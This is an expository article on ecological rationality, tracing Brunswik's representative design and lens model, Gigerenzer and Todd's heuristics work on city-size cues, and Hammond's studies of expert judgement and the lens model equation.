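# Ecological rationality: from Brunswik's representative design to Todd's adaptive toolbox

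## The idea that good judgement depends on the environment

The central claim of ecological rationality, an idea from cognitive science, is that no way of deciding is good or bad in itself. A rule that works well for a person in one environment can work badly for the same person in another. "Trust your doctor" is such a rule. Patients who follow it accept whatever test or operation the doctor recommends, so they don't have to read medical studies or work out risks. Even people who are able to do this often prefer to trust their doctor. Of 133 male economists, two thirds had relied on their doctors about prostate cancer screening without informing themselves of its pros and cons.

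Todd and Gigerenzer (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Situations*, argue that whether it is sensible to trust your doctor depends on the medical system. They name three conditions under which the rule works badly for patients. First, doctors may order tests to protect themselves against lawsuits. Among 824 American surgeons, obstetricians and other specialists at high risk of litigation, 93% reported doing so. Second, doctors who earn a fee for each service have a reason to recommend more services than the patient needs. Third, some doctors do not understand the statistics behind their own advice. Misunderstanding of this kind also occurs among counsellors: only one of 32 professional HIV counsellors in Germany could tell a low-risk client with a positive test the correct probability of infection. Trust is a quick and easy way to get good care when none of these conditions holds,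 but it can lead to an unnecessary operation when one does. The figures describe doctors and counsellors, and do not compare the health of patients who trust with that of patients who ask questions, so the example illustrates the idea without testing it.

Ecological rationality is the fit between a way of deciding and the structure of the environment in which someone uses it, measured by how well the decider fares there. The fit comes in degrees. It depends on the decider's interests, so a rule that harms the patients who use it fits poorly even if it makes money for the clinic. The decider need not understand the fit. Todd and Gigerenzer separate the environment as a person perceives it, which affects what the person does, from the environment as it is, which determines whether the decision turns out well. Patients can rarely see whether a doctor fears a lawsuit, for example, so a patient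 can do well by a rule without knowing why, or badly without any mistake in reasoning. One can repair a bad fit either by teaching patients to question their doctors or by changing the law and the fees until trust is safe.

*Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022) describes older theories of rationality as commonly assuming that a single policy is best everywhere. The usual candidate is maximising expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the option with the highest sum. Someone who assumes that one policy is best everywhere has no reason to ask in which environments another might work better.

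The environment also helps to explain what people do, as distinct from how well they do it. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer report that only 28% of Americans were potential organ donors, against 99.9% of the French. They argue that most people in both countries follow the same rule, "if there's a default choice, stick with it", but that in most American states people have to opt in to become donors, while in France they are donors unless they opt out. The example is good evidence that the same rule can produce opposite behaviour in different environments. To judge whether the rule serves the people who follow it, we would also need to know what they wanted.

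### Which of two cities is larger?

The question of whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A choice like this between two objects is a *paired comparison*. The *criterion* is the fact the person is trying to judge but cannot observe, here the population. A *cue* is information the person has that predicts the criterion imperfectly, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top German league.

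Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, turned this problem into a test bed. They took all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants as their *reference class*, the defined population of objects to which the question applies, and recorded nine yes-or-no cues for each city. Eighty-three cities make 3,403 possible pairs. For every cue they looked at the pairs in which one city had the feature and the other did not, and counted how often the city with the feature was the larger. That share is the *cue validity*. If R is the number of such pairs in which the cue points to the right city, and W the number in which it points to the wrong one, then

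v = R / (R + W).

The soccer-team cue has a validity of 0.87. The other cues range from 1.00 for being the national capital to 0.51, barely better than chance, for having been part of East Germany. Gigerenzer and Goldstein called this measure "ecological validity", but the psychologist Egon Brunswik had already used that term for the correlation between a cue and the criterion. The term "cue validity" avoids confusing the two.

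A high validity does not make a cue useful by itself, because the cue must also separate the two cities. One city in the 83 is the national capital, so the capital cue distinguishes the cities in only 82 of the 3,403 pairs, about 2%. The soccer cue does so in about 30%. Suppose that someone uses soccer alone and guesses whenever both cities have a team or neither has one. The expected share of correct answers is

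0.30 × 0.87 + 0.70 × 0.50 ≈ 0.61.

A person who uses the capital cue in the same way gets about 0.51, although that cue is never wrong.

The soccer rule is a simple *heuristic*, a rule for deciding that deliberately ignores part of the information. It leaves out eight of the nine cues. Hamburg and Cologne show what it costs to do that, and also why it is not obvious what to do instead. Both cities had top-league teams, so soccer gives no answer. Hamburg is a city-state and thus a state capital, which Cologne is not, and that cue has a validity of 0.77. On the other hand Cologne's licence plates carry a single letter, a mark of larger cities with a validity of 0.75, and Hamburg's carry two. One person might weigh these cues and add them up, another might count how many favour each city, and a third might go by the most valid cue that separates the pair and disregard the rest. (Hamburg is the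 larger.)

Which of these methods does best depends on *environment structure*, the statistical properties of the setting. These include how well the cues predict the criterion, how much they overlap and how many cases a person can learn from. A second cue that nearly always agrees with the first adds little. Correlations between pairs of the nine city cues range from −0.25 to 0.54, with an average absolute value of 0.19. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer match counting favourable cues to environments where the cues are about equally valid and overlap little, and going by the best cue to environments where validities differ widely and the cues overlap more.

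All these properties can change with the reference class. For example, the university cue distinguishes between the two cities in about half of the pairs drawn from the full set of 83 German cities. It would almost never do so among the cities with more than half a million people, because nearly all of them have a university.

### Two standards for a good judgement

Psychologists have used two standards to judge whether a rule serves someone well. *Coherence* is consistency with logic and probability theory, and *correspondence* is accuracy or success in the world. In *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, Gigerenzer and Todd illustrate the difference with a person who believes that Elvis Presley is alive with a probability of 90% and dead with a probability of 10%. These beliefs are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%, but they are a poor guide to action if they lead the person to wait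 in cornfields for Elvis's spaceship. Judgements can also be mostly accurate without being coherent. Someone who judges Hamburg larger than Cologne, Cologne larger than Bremen and Bremen larger than Hamburg has broken a rule of logic, but may still be right about most pairs of German cities. Gigerenzer and Todd choose correspondence, and count speed and using little information along with accuracy. They note that a person must meet every coherence requirement to count as rational, whereas accuracy and speed can be traded off, and sometimes a quick answer matters more than an exact one.

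To test a judgement by its correspondence with the world, somebody has to know the right answer. A census supplies it for city populations. But Gigerenzer and Todd also illustrate the variety of decision methods with the young Charles Darwin's list of reasons for and against marrying, and no comparable record could show whether he chose correctly. Much of the evidence for ecological rationality therefore comes from inferences about checkable facts, and it is less clear how to extend it to preferences.

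Ecological rationality differs from its main rival, the heuristics-and-biases programme of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in the standard it uses for good judgement. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) argues that people answer difficult questions about probability with a few heuristics, which are generally useful but sometimes produce "severe and systematic errors". In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer and not a lawyer. Some participants were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the numbers were the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or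 5.44, but participants in both conditions gave essentially the same answers. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people had judged by resemblance to a stereotype and had more or less ignored the proportions. They counted this as an error because it departs from probability theory, so their standard was coherence.

Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, objects that the heuristics-and-biases programme blamed every discrepancy between judgement and norm on the human mind and never on the norm. He admits that he is a party to the dispute. The two camps agree on more than the dispute suggests, and Tversky and Kahneman's first example could have come from Gigerenzer's side. People judge distance partly by clarity, so a sharply visible object looks near. The rule has some validity within any one scene, because more distant objects look hazier, but across scenes it leads people to overestimate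 distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when the air is clear. Both camps would accept that the rule works in one setting and fails in another. They disagree about how often people are in the wrong setting and about whether violating probability theory is a mistake at all. The second disagreement is sharpest over a puzzle about a bank teller named Linda.

### People, places and dates

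Egon Brunswik worked in Vienna and, from the later 1930s until his death in 1955, at Berkeley. He wanted experimenters to sample situations as carefully as they sample people, and he called this representative design. Herbert Simon, an American who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, published his two founding papers on bounded rationality in 1955 and 1956. The second paper contains a model of an organism searching for food. In 1990 Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Kenneth Hammond continued Brunswik's work at the University of Colorado from the 1950s and set out the contrast between coherence and correspondence in a 1996 book.

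In the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer formed a research group, the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition, at a Max Planck institute in Munich and then moved it to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Peter Todd was a member. The group's 1999 book, *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, presents the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" in its opening chapter. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) summarised the book for a journal readership in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*. Todd, Gigerenzer and their colleagues later published *Ecological Rationality: Intelligence in the World* (2012).

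Gigerenzer introduced the term "ecological rationality" in response to a dispute over Simon's legacy. By his account, some economists took Simon's "bounded rationality" to mean optimisation with extra constraints, and some psychologists took it to mean irrationality. Simon had meant neither, and Gigerenzer wanted the new term to restore the role of the environment.

### Three questions to carry through the cases

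Hertwig and colleagues hold that a theory of rationality has to account for the mind's information processing, the environment to which the mind adapts, and the intersection of the two. A reader can therefore ask of any study how the researchers sampled or described the environment, what process they proposed for the judgement, and how well that process matched the environment, and by what measure.

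The city problem shows why the description of the environment needs scrutiny. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used every German city above a minimum size, so their result did not depend on which cities happened to be sampled. But they chose the minimum, the country and the nine cues, and different choices could have favoured a different method. Researchers have no agreed way of making such choices. Todd and Gigerenzer conceded in 2007 that the vocabulary for describing environments was still badly incomplete.

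Gigerenzer and Todd ask for a model of the decision process precise enough to run as a computer program, with explicit steps for finding information, stopping the search and reaching a decision. A vaguer proposal, such as "people go by resemblance", is hard to refute because it fits almost any answer. But a model's precision is not evidence that people think that way. In their 1996 simulations, Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed for the time being that their model described people correctly, and tested how accurate its judgements would be. Even if a rule works well, experiments with people are needed to show that they use it.

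The match is the hardest of the three to establish. A percentage of correct answers means little unless we know how rival methods do on the same problems. If researchers call a rule ecologically rational whenever it succeeds, the term is also circular and explains nothing. To avoid this, they have to identify which property of the environment makes the rule succeed, and then show that the rule fails where that property is missing.

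## Brunswik's survey of one student's size judgements

To say how well a way of judging fits an environment, a researcher has to know what the environment contains. Egon Brunswik tried to find this out for one person in a study published in 1944. An assistant repeatedly stopped a university student during her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. This let Brunswik calculate how accurately she judged the sizes of the things she encountered.

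Size makes a good test because the eye does not register it directly. An object's image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shrinks as the object moves away. For an object that faces the viewer, the image size P is proportional to B / D, where B is the object's physical size and D is its distance. A small image can therefore come from a small object nearby or a large one far away. Yet a friend who walks away seems to stay the same height. Psychologists call this *size constancy*. They had often demonstrated it in laboratories, and Brunswik wanted to know how well it works elsewhere.

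Brunswik had trained in Vienna at Karl Bühler's Psychological Institute and had joined in the discussions of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to base knowledge on logic and observation. According to Science News' *A Maverick Reclaimed*, Viennese intellectuals were debating whether knowledge of the world is certain or closer to an educated guess, and Brunswik took the second view. Edward Tolman, head of the psychology department at Berkeley, met him in Vienna in 1933 and invited him to California, where Brunswik joined the faculty in 1937. His theory is called *probabilistic functionalism*. It is functionalist because it concerns what perception achieves for a person or animal, and probabilistic because the signs that perception relies on are never fully reliable.

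### The survey and its results

Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage report in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (2004) that the interruptions came at random intervals over four weeks. The student in effect chose the objects, because she was always asked about whatever she was attending to. She wrote down the object's physical size as it looked to her and as she judged it on reflection. She also tried to look as a painter does and estimate the size of the image, disregarding the object's actual size. Finally, she estimated its distance. The assistant made separate estimates from the same spot before taking the measurements.

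Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, reports 174 situations, though Dhami and colleagues put the number at 180. He analysed the 93 in which the length or height the student judged was at right angles to her line of sight, because judging the size of a tilted object also involves judging its shape. The largest size was about 100,000 times the smallest, so he used logarithms, which turn equal ratios into equal steps.

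The student's judgements of physical size correlated with the measured sizes at about 0.99. She was much worse at judging the sizes of the retinal images, even though the eye receives these directly and physical size only indirectly. Her estimates of the images correlated with their actual sizes at between 0.57 and 0.85, and some were wrong by a factor of ten despite her conscious effort.

The larger objects provide the best evidence of how she judged size. Over all 93 situations, the size of an object correlated with the size of its image at 0.70, so a person could have judged size fairly well from the image alone. But most of that correlation came from tiny objects. People cannot see things clearly from closer than about ten inches, so a very small thing always casts a small image. Among the 59 objects longer than 10 cm, the correlation fell to 0.14, which made the image nearly useless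 as a guide to size. The student's judgements of these objects still correlated with their real sizes at 0.95, so she must have been allowing for distance.

### How accurate a correlation of 0.99 is

Beginners in statistics told Brunswik that correlations this high "do not exist" in psychology. He granted that this was broadly correct for comparisons between people, and explained his own result by the enormous range of sizes. A correlation measures errors against the spread of the things that a person judges. Let s be the standard deviation of the true sizes on the logarithmic scale, and e the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are unrelated to size, then

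r = s / √(s² + e²).

If the typical error is 0.15, judgements are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4. When sizes are spread over five powers of ten, s is roughly 1 and r is 0.99. The same errors about objects that differed little in size, with an s of 0.15, would give an r of 0.71.

The student's worst errors were about half a logarithmic unit, a factor of three or even four, which is like mistaking a one-metre table for a three-metre one. Brunswik thought that people rarely make larger errors in daily life, which is probably true, but the correlation of 0.99 makes her judgements seem more precise than they were. It depends on the objects around her as well as on her judgement, so it isn't directly comparable with a correlation from a study in which the objects were more alike.

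A correlation also does not reflect a constant bias, so the student's would have been the same if she had doubled every estimate. Brunswik therefore looked at the direction of her errors as well. The student overestimated near objects more often than far ones, and tended to underestimate the far ones slightly. Her judgements were thus a compromise between the physical size and the size of the image, though much closer to the physical size. Laboratory experiments had found the same compromise, and the survey showed that it occurs in ordinary life too.

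He used the data to check two other textbook findings. The data fit Weber's law, which holds that errors grow in proportion to the size of the thing judged. They did not show the vertical illusion, in which people see an upright line in a laboratory drawing as longer than a horizontal line of equal length. The student showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. With only 25 vertical extents and 57 horizontal ones, this is weak evidence against the illusion, but it gives reason to doubt that a few T-shaped or L-shaped line drawings can represent all the upright things people look at.

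Some critics suspected that the student relied more on knowledge and memory than on sight, since everyone knows roughly how long a pencil is. Brunswik replied that her first impressions and considered judgements differed from each other about as much as either differed from the measurements, so the two were distinct. This defence is weak because the correlations among all three were above 0.98. The objection matters for studying vision, but much less for studying how accurately a person judges size by whatever means.

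The survey gives strong evidence that its results hold across situations, but weak evidence that they hold across people. The assistant's estimates were as accurate as the student's, with a correlation of 0.99, but the assistant was only one more person and judged the same objects. Dhami and colleagues mention a later replication by the psychologist Dukes in 1951.

### What laboratory experiments left out

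Brunswik meant the survey mainly as a demonstration of method. Psychologists of his time used *systematic design*, in which the experimenter varies a few chosen factors and holds the others constant. He objected that this changes how the factors vary together. In the Galton bar experiment, for example, an observer compares the lengths of two halves of a bar at the same distance, so the longer half always casts the longer image. Because the experimenter has "tied" physical size to image size, he cannot tell from the result which of the two the observer responds to.

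Factorial designs, which combine every level of each factor with every level of the others, have the opposite effect. In one experiment on rats that pulled strings for food, the researchers varied five factors, including string length and time since the last feeding, at three levels each, and tested one rat in each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The design forces the correlations between the factors to zero, whatever they are outside the experiment. Brunswik did something similar in a study of first impressions, when he asked soldiers to wear identical clothing and adopt the same posture for their photographs. Clothes and bearing probably go with personality to some extent, and a judge who has learned to use them cannot do so with such pictures.

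During the Second World War, recruits took a test of depth perception in which they lined up rods using almost no cue except the slight difference between the two eyes' views. Scores on the test had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aeroplane, where many other cues are available.

Brunswik thought systematic experiments could show that something is possible, "at least under certain conditions", and that this is often all a researcher wants. But he thought they could not show how much each of several competing factors counts in ordinary life, because the experimenter has decided how much each one varies. His alternative was *representative design*, which leaves the natural variation as it is and separates the factors afterwards with statistics. In the survey, for instance, the correlation between judged and physical size was still 0.98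 after he had statistically removed the influence of image size.

He also accused psychologists of a "double standard" because they took care to test enough people but showed them only a handful of objects. One study of whether people can see intelligence in a face had 63 judges and 12 faces, and another had 323 judges and films of 15 students. In the most extreme case, a crowd tried to tell a railroad president from a "feeble-minded criminal", with one of each on a stage. The crowd failed, and a psychologist offered this as proof that nobody can judge character from appearance. Hammond (1998) states in *Representative Design* that results extend only to the kinds of people and circumstances that the researcher has sampled. Hammond, who had studied under Brunswik, found the same mistake still appearing in journals several times a year.

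In Brunswik's own study of first impressions, 25 judges rated 46 photographs, and their ratings of one trait influenced their ratings of another, which is known as a halo effect. He calculated the uncertainty of this result in two ways. He got a correlation of 0.62 with a standard error of 0.09 when he treated the photographs as the sample, and an average correlation of 0.57 with a standard error of 0.04 when he treated the judges as the sample. The two standard errors are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that new photographs would change the result more than new judges would. Brunswik suspected that this is generally true, because people resemble one another more than situations do.

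Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, describes the change as a quarter turn of the data table. Each row is usually a person, with columns for a few tests, but in Brunswik's table each row is a situation, and there may be only one column, for a single person.

### The lens model

Brunswik used the *lens model* to explain how the student could be so accurate about something her eyes did not register. The model is a diagram shaped like a lens seen from the side. The criterion, such as the distance of a house, is at the left end. Lines fan out from it to a column of cues in the middle, which are the traces it leaves at the eye. A second set of lines runs from the cues and converges on the judgement at the right end.

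Each part of the diagram has its own correlation. The one between a cue and the criterion is the cue's *ecological validity*, which belongs to the environment and would be the same if nobody were looking. The one between a cue and the judgement Brunswik called *utilisation*, a measure of how far the person follows that cue. The correlation between the two ends is the person's achievement. (Hammond and his colleagues later used an equation that connects these quantities.)

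A student of Brunswik's subject, Stanford Seidner, estimated some ecological validities for distance from magazine photographs. Points higher up in a picture tended to be farther away, with a correlation of about 0.6. The number of distinguishable things between two points had a validity of about 0.4 as a sign of the depth between them, and brightness had a validity of about 0.2 as a sign of distance. Nobody could judge distance well from any one of these cues, but a person who combines them can do better because the cues are not all wrong at once. Brunswik compared this to sending a message over a noisy line, where repeating it in different words makes the receiver more likely to get it right.

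So no particular cue is necessary. Someone who closes one eye loses the difference between the two eyes' views but can still use height in the picture. Brunswik called this substitution of one cue for another *vicarious functioning* and considered it the most important feature of perception and of purposeful behaviour in general. Dhami and colleagues illustrate it with a judge who has to predict whether a defendant will abscond on bail. If the file does not show how strong the defendant's ties to the community are, the judge may use age instead, believing the two are related. An experiment that holds all but one cue constant prevents such substitution, so it cannot show how people manage when a cue is missing.

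The model also includes a standard for good judgement. Brunswik wrote that in a well-adjusted perceiver, the cues should rank in the same order by utilisation as by ecological validity. He added that one should also consider the resources needed to use a cue. Seeing depth with two coordinated eyes, for example, requires an elaborate apparatus. This standard is close to what Todd and Gigerenzer later meant by ecological rationality.

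Brunswik had little evidence that people meet this standard. He had no representative data on how strongly people follow most distance cues, so he filled in that side of his diagram from a 1925 laboratory study that used contrived drawings, the kind of experiment he was criticising. For one cue, image size, he could use the survey. Among objects longer than 10 cm, those with larger images tended to be nearer, with a correlation of −0.34 between image size and distance. The corresponding correlation for the student's judgements was −0.47, which is in the right direction and perhaps a little too strong. This does not prove that she relied on image size, because using any other good cue to distance would also have made her judgements correlate with it.

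### Three ways to be representative

Brunswik named three ways of making a set of situations representative. The best is to draw them at random from a defined population, as the survey tried to do. The second, which he called canvassing, is to deliberately pick cases that cover the main varieties, but he thought this gave only a primitive coverage of the environment. The third is to include the whole population. He doubted that this was feasible, and for the situations in a person's life it surely is not, but it can be done where a complete list exists, as it did for Gigerenzer and Goldstein's German cities.

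Brunswik acknowledged that the survey had taken "an almost inordinate amount of working time" for one student and one kind of judgement, and that a full programme would need large teams of researchers and new mathematical methods. In later work he replaced the outside world with photographs. The psychologist Julian Hochberg objected that still pictures remove the cues that come from movement, and that Brunswik had not chosen them at random. Brunswik also allowed mixed designs, which combine experimental control with natural variation, and he expected them to become more common than purely representative designs. Hammond later developed a version in which the experimenter builds cases with the same statistical properties as real ones.

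### Hull, Lewin, Postman and Hilgard

The first public clash came at a symposium in Chicago in 1941. Clark Hull, a leading learning theorist, wanted psychology to discover strict laws like those of physics. By Hammond's account, he denied that "probability laws" had any place in the science and said that anyone who proposed them must have given up the search for real ones, as Brunswik seemed to have done. Kurt Lewin agreed with Brunswik that the environment deserved study, and used the word "ecology" for it. But he separated the relations between outside stimulus and response from the forces within the person, and he sided with Hull on strict laws.

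Brunswik replied that Hull had misunderstood him. He accepted that strict laws exist, and his survey contained one. Physical size, distance and image size obey the geometry of optics exactly. If one holds any of the three constant by calculation, the other two correlate perfectly (+1 or −1). When distance varies, as it does in life, the correlation between physical and image size is only 0.70, or 0.14 for the larger objects. An exact law is thus compatible with an unreliable cue. A psychologist who knows only the optical law has not yet learned how well a person copes with that unreliability.

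Brunswik had also tried using the learning theorists' own method, the rat maze. In their mazes, one path always led to food and the other never did. In 1939 he gave rats a maze in which both sides sometimes held food, at different rates. In a short series of trials, the rats learned to tell the sides apart when food was on one side 75% of the time and on the other 25%, but not when the split was 67 to 33. Animals can evidently learn a connection that holds only some of the time, as his theory requires. Most learning theorists ignored the result.

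Other psychologists responded to Brunswik at a conference in Berkeley in 1953, and the exchange appeared in print in 1955. Leo Postman, whom Brunswik had thanked for advice in his last book, defended the search for general laws. Ernest Hilgard remarked that representative designs are "no more foolproof" than systematic ones. He had a point, since random sampling does not help a researcher who samples from the wrong population or measures the wrong thing. In his reply, Brunswik conceded that the ideal would require huge joint projects with a practically limitless number of variables. Hammond admires the reply, while Dhami and colleagues judge it insufficient. Brunswik had no chance to improve it. He was ill with severe high blood pressure and took his own life in July 1955, at the age of 52. He had supervised four graduate students in 18 years at Berkeley.

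Hammond sorted the resistance to representative design since then into two objections. The first is that sampling situations is difficult or impossible, an objection he expected recordings and computer displays to weaken. The second is that many experimenters don't want to generalise beyond the laboratory, only to find out whether a hypothesis holds under the conditions that test it. Hammond saw no way to overcome this objection. It is a good reason to leave representative design aside when the hypothesis concerns what a mechanism can do, but it doesn't justify concluding from laboratory problems that people in general judge well or badly.

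### Which situations to sample

Sampling requires a reference class, which is much harder to define for situations than for people. Brunswik saw that "the sizes of physical objects" is not a definite collection, since anyone can measure a table, its leg, a scratch on the leg or the gap between two tables. He therefore let the perceiver define the class, as the sizes to which this student attended as things that she might handle or walk towards. This gave a definite collection, and its sizes formed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. But it makes the environment depend on the person's interests. A carpenter would attend to other things, as might the same student during her holidays. Brunswik also conceded that he had not defined the class precisely.

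The choice can change the results a great deal. Seidner repeated his analysis of distance cues using 20 random points in each of 30 photographs of scenes from one person's daily routine. He treated points that fell on the sky as lying at a fixed, large distance, and calculated the ecological validities with and without them.

| Cue to distance | Magazine pictures | Daily scenes, with sky | Daily scenes, without sky |
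|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the picture | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Things in the space between two points | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.15 or 0.22, depending on the measure |
| Brightness | 0.23 | 0.39 | −0.06 |

Brightness is the best or nearly the best cue if the sky counts as part of the environment, and worthless if it does not. Statistics cannot settle whether to include the sky, because that depends on whether people's purposes ever require them to judge its distance. A researcher testing whether perceivers rank cues in order of validity would therefore reach different verdicts on the same perceivers, depending on whether the sky was included. Dhami and colleagues regard the theoretical problem of defining the reference class as unsolved.

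### How "ecological validity" changed its meaning

For Brunswik, ecological validity was a number attached to a cue. Most psychologists now use the term for how closely an experiment resembles the "real world" or how far its results extend to it. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) found that researchers apply the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, methods, data and theories, often without defining it. Hammond attributed the new usage to people confusing ecological validity with representative design. He dated the change to the early 1970s but could not say who began it.

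Two psychologists did much to spread the term "ecological validity". In 1977 Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied child development, redefined it: a study has ecological validity if the setting, as the participants experience it, has the properties the investigator supposes it to have. A strange laboratory room can meet this condition if the study is about how children behave in strange places. In 1978 the memory researcher Ulric Neisser opened a conference by complaining that his field had concentrated on artificial tasks, such as learning lists of unrelated words, that lacked ecological validity. In 1989 Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder declared the study of everyday memory bankrupt, and the dispute went on through the 1990s. In *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research* (2004), Kvavilashvili and Ellis trace the dispute and show that the two sides were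 closer than they sounded, since Neisser had never asked anyone to abandon the laboratory.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now defines "ecological validity" in the newer sense and argues that a change of meaning is not in itself wrong, because ideas develop. That is fair, but this change has caused a problem. Brunswik's representative design requires researchers to name the population of situations their results should apply to and show how they sampled it. Researchers who call a study "ecologically valid" in the current sense can claim that its results apply beyond the study without doing either. Holleman and colleagues recommend that psychologists stop appealing to the real world in general and specify the context they want to understand.

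## Testing experts on real and invented cases

Brunswik's survey dealt with one student and one kind of judgement. Kenneth Hammond applied the lens model to professionals, beginning in the 1950s with psychologists who estimated patients' intelligence from inkblot tests. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues later asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 stretches of two-lane road in rural Colorado (*The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, 1984; journal version, *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition*, 1987). The criterion was the number of accidents per vehicle mile, averaged over seven years. Highway safety experts helped choose ten cues, including lane width, shoulder width and the number of curves per mile. The researchers took eight from highway department records and counted the other two, curves and roadside obstacles, from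 film.

Each engineer judged the roads from film strips, from bar graphs of the ten cues, and by writing a formula that turned the cues into an accident rate, with at least a week between methods. A bar graph doesn't show the road itself, but it does show a combination of lane width, curves and traffic that occurs on a real one. In 1966 Hammond had distinguished *substantive sampling*, which takes real situations with their content, as Brunswik did, from *formal sampling*, which preserves only the statistical properties of the environment: the number of cues, the spread of their values, the correlations between them and their ecological validities. The bar graphs preserved these properties because each described an actual road. A researcher who knows the properties can also invent roads that share them and test engineers in an office. Hammond recommended this until technology made it easier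 to bring real situations into the laboratory.

The researcher must first identify the properties, which may mean interviewing practitioners, watching them work or going through old files. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer warned that formal sampling was "no easy road to success", because there are so many possible combinations that researchers have to know which ones matter. Formal sampling also leaves the reference class undefined. Hammond and his colleagues dropped one road from the safety analysis because they thought its high accident rate made it unrepresentative. Dropping it is defensible, since one extreme value can dominate a correlation, but a highway department would presumably want its engineers to recognise exactly that road.

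### The lens model equation

In 1975 Hammond and three colleagues named their approach *social judgement theory*. It is a framework for describing judgements and makes no testable claims of its own about how people judge. The usual procedure is to show a person many cases and then fit a multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the person's judgements. Researchers call the result the person's *policy*. If they know the criterion, they can fit a second regression that predicts it from the same cues. Hammond and his co-workers published an equation connecting the two in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker simplified it the same year:

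r = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

- r is achievement, the correlation between judgements and criterion.
- Re is the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it. It measures how predictable the environment is.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how steadily the person applies a policy.
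- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It measures how well the person's policy matches the environment, and Hammond called it knowledge.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the criterion and of the judgements that the two regressions fail to predict.

The equation holds because each regression splits what it predicts into a weighted sum of cues and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue. The remainder is therefore uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, including the one from the other regression. Judgements can then correlate with the criterion only through the two weighted sums, which gives the first term, or through the two remainders, which gives the second.

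Suppose an engineer has a G of 0.95, an Rs of 0.9 and a C of zero, and Re is 0.8. (On the Colorado roads, Re was 0.81 after correction for overfitting.) His achievement is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.68. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.76 and perfect knowledge to 0.72. Both together would raise it to 0.80, the environment's limit when C is zero. He would gain more by applying what he knows consistently than by learning more about roads.

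Separating the three can reverse a conclusion. In a 1963 study, clinicians at three levels of sophistication predicted the IQ scores of 30 patients from ten features of their inkblot tests. The original conclusion was that performance did not improve with experience. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how Hammond reanalysed the data. He found that Re was 0.79, so nobody could have scored much higher than 0.79. The groups were equally consistent, but the more sophisticated ones had a higher G.

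In the highway study, the researchers used the equation to explain a failed prediction. Hammond thought of intuition and analysis as the two ends of a continuum, and expected judgements to be most accurate when the engineer's way of thinking matched the task, which is in effect a claim about ecological rationality. The engineers also judged how attractive the roads were, with the ratings of 91 citizens as the criterion, and Hammond expected the film strips to work best because they encourage intuition. But 18 of the 21 engineers did best with their formulas. They had no theory of what makes a road attractive, so most of them added up the cues. The citizens' ratings also happened to be almost exactly a weighted sum, and a formula, unlike a person, applies the same weights every time. When the researchers compared G instead of achievement, the formulas' advantage disappeared, and 14 of the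 21 engineers did better with the film or the bar graphs. Across all the tasks, a closer match between thinking and task was modestly associated with higher accuracy.

When judging safety, 11 of the 21 engineers were more accurate with the film or the bar graphs than with their own formulas. One of them had meant to give his less important cues a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, and his achievement fell to 0.07.

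A high G does not show that a person weights the cues correctly, because G compares the outputs of two policies, and very different weights can produce similar outputs. The best weighted sum of the ten safety cues had a correlation of 0.863 with the accident rates, before correction. A sum that gave every cue the same weight, in the right direction, had a correlation of 0.769. Someone who applied equal weights perfectly would have a G of 0.769 / 0.863, or 0.89, without knowing which cues matter most. Rs can be low because the person judges inconsistently or because they consistently follow a rule that isn't a weighted sum, and researchers have to show the same cases twice to tell which. The terms are also not independent of one another, since Brehmer found that people judge less consistently when the environment is less predictable. They keep changing their policy in response to feedback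 that is partly noise.

Hammond also used these measures to teach. In a 1965 experiment, he and a colleague told learners how strongly they were using each cue and how strongly they should have been. They improved more than learners who were told only the right answer after each case. Later research suggests that most of the benefit comes from the second kind of information, which is about the environment.

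### What Brunswik's followers did

Social judgement theorists often said that their commitment to representative design set them apart from other psychologists. To check this, Dhami and colleagues searched the literature up to July 1999 for studies that had captured people's policies, and found 143. They classed 74 of these as Brunswikian, based on the works the studies cited, and used the other 69 for comparison.

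Of the 74 studies, 32 used real cases, and most of what they did matched what Brunswik had asked for. The typical study showed about 50 cases to about 26 people, so it avoided the "double standard" he had criticised. At least 12 drew their cases at random, although another 12 did not report how they chose them.

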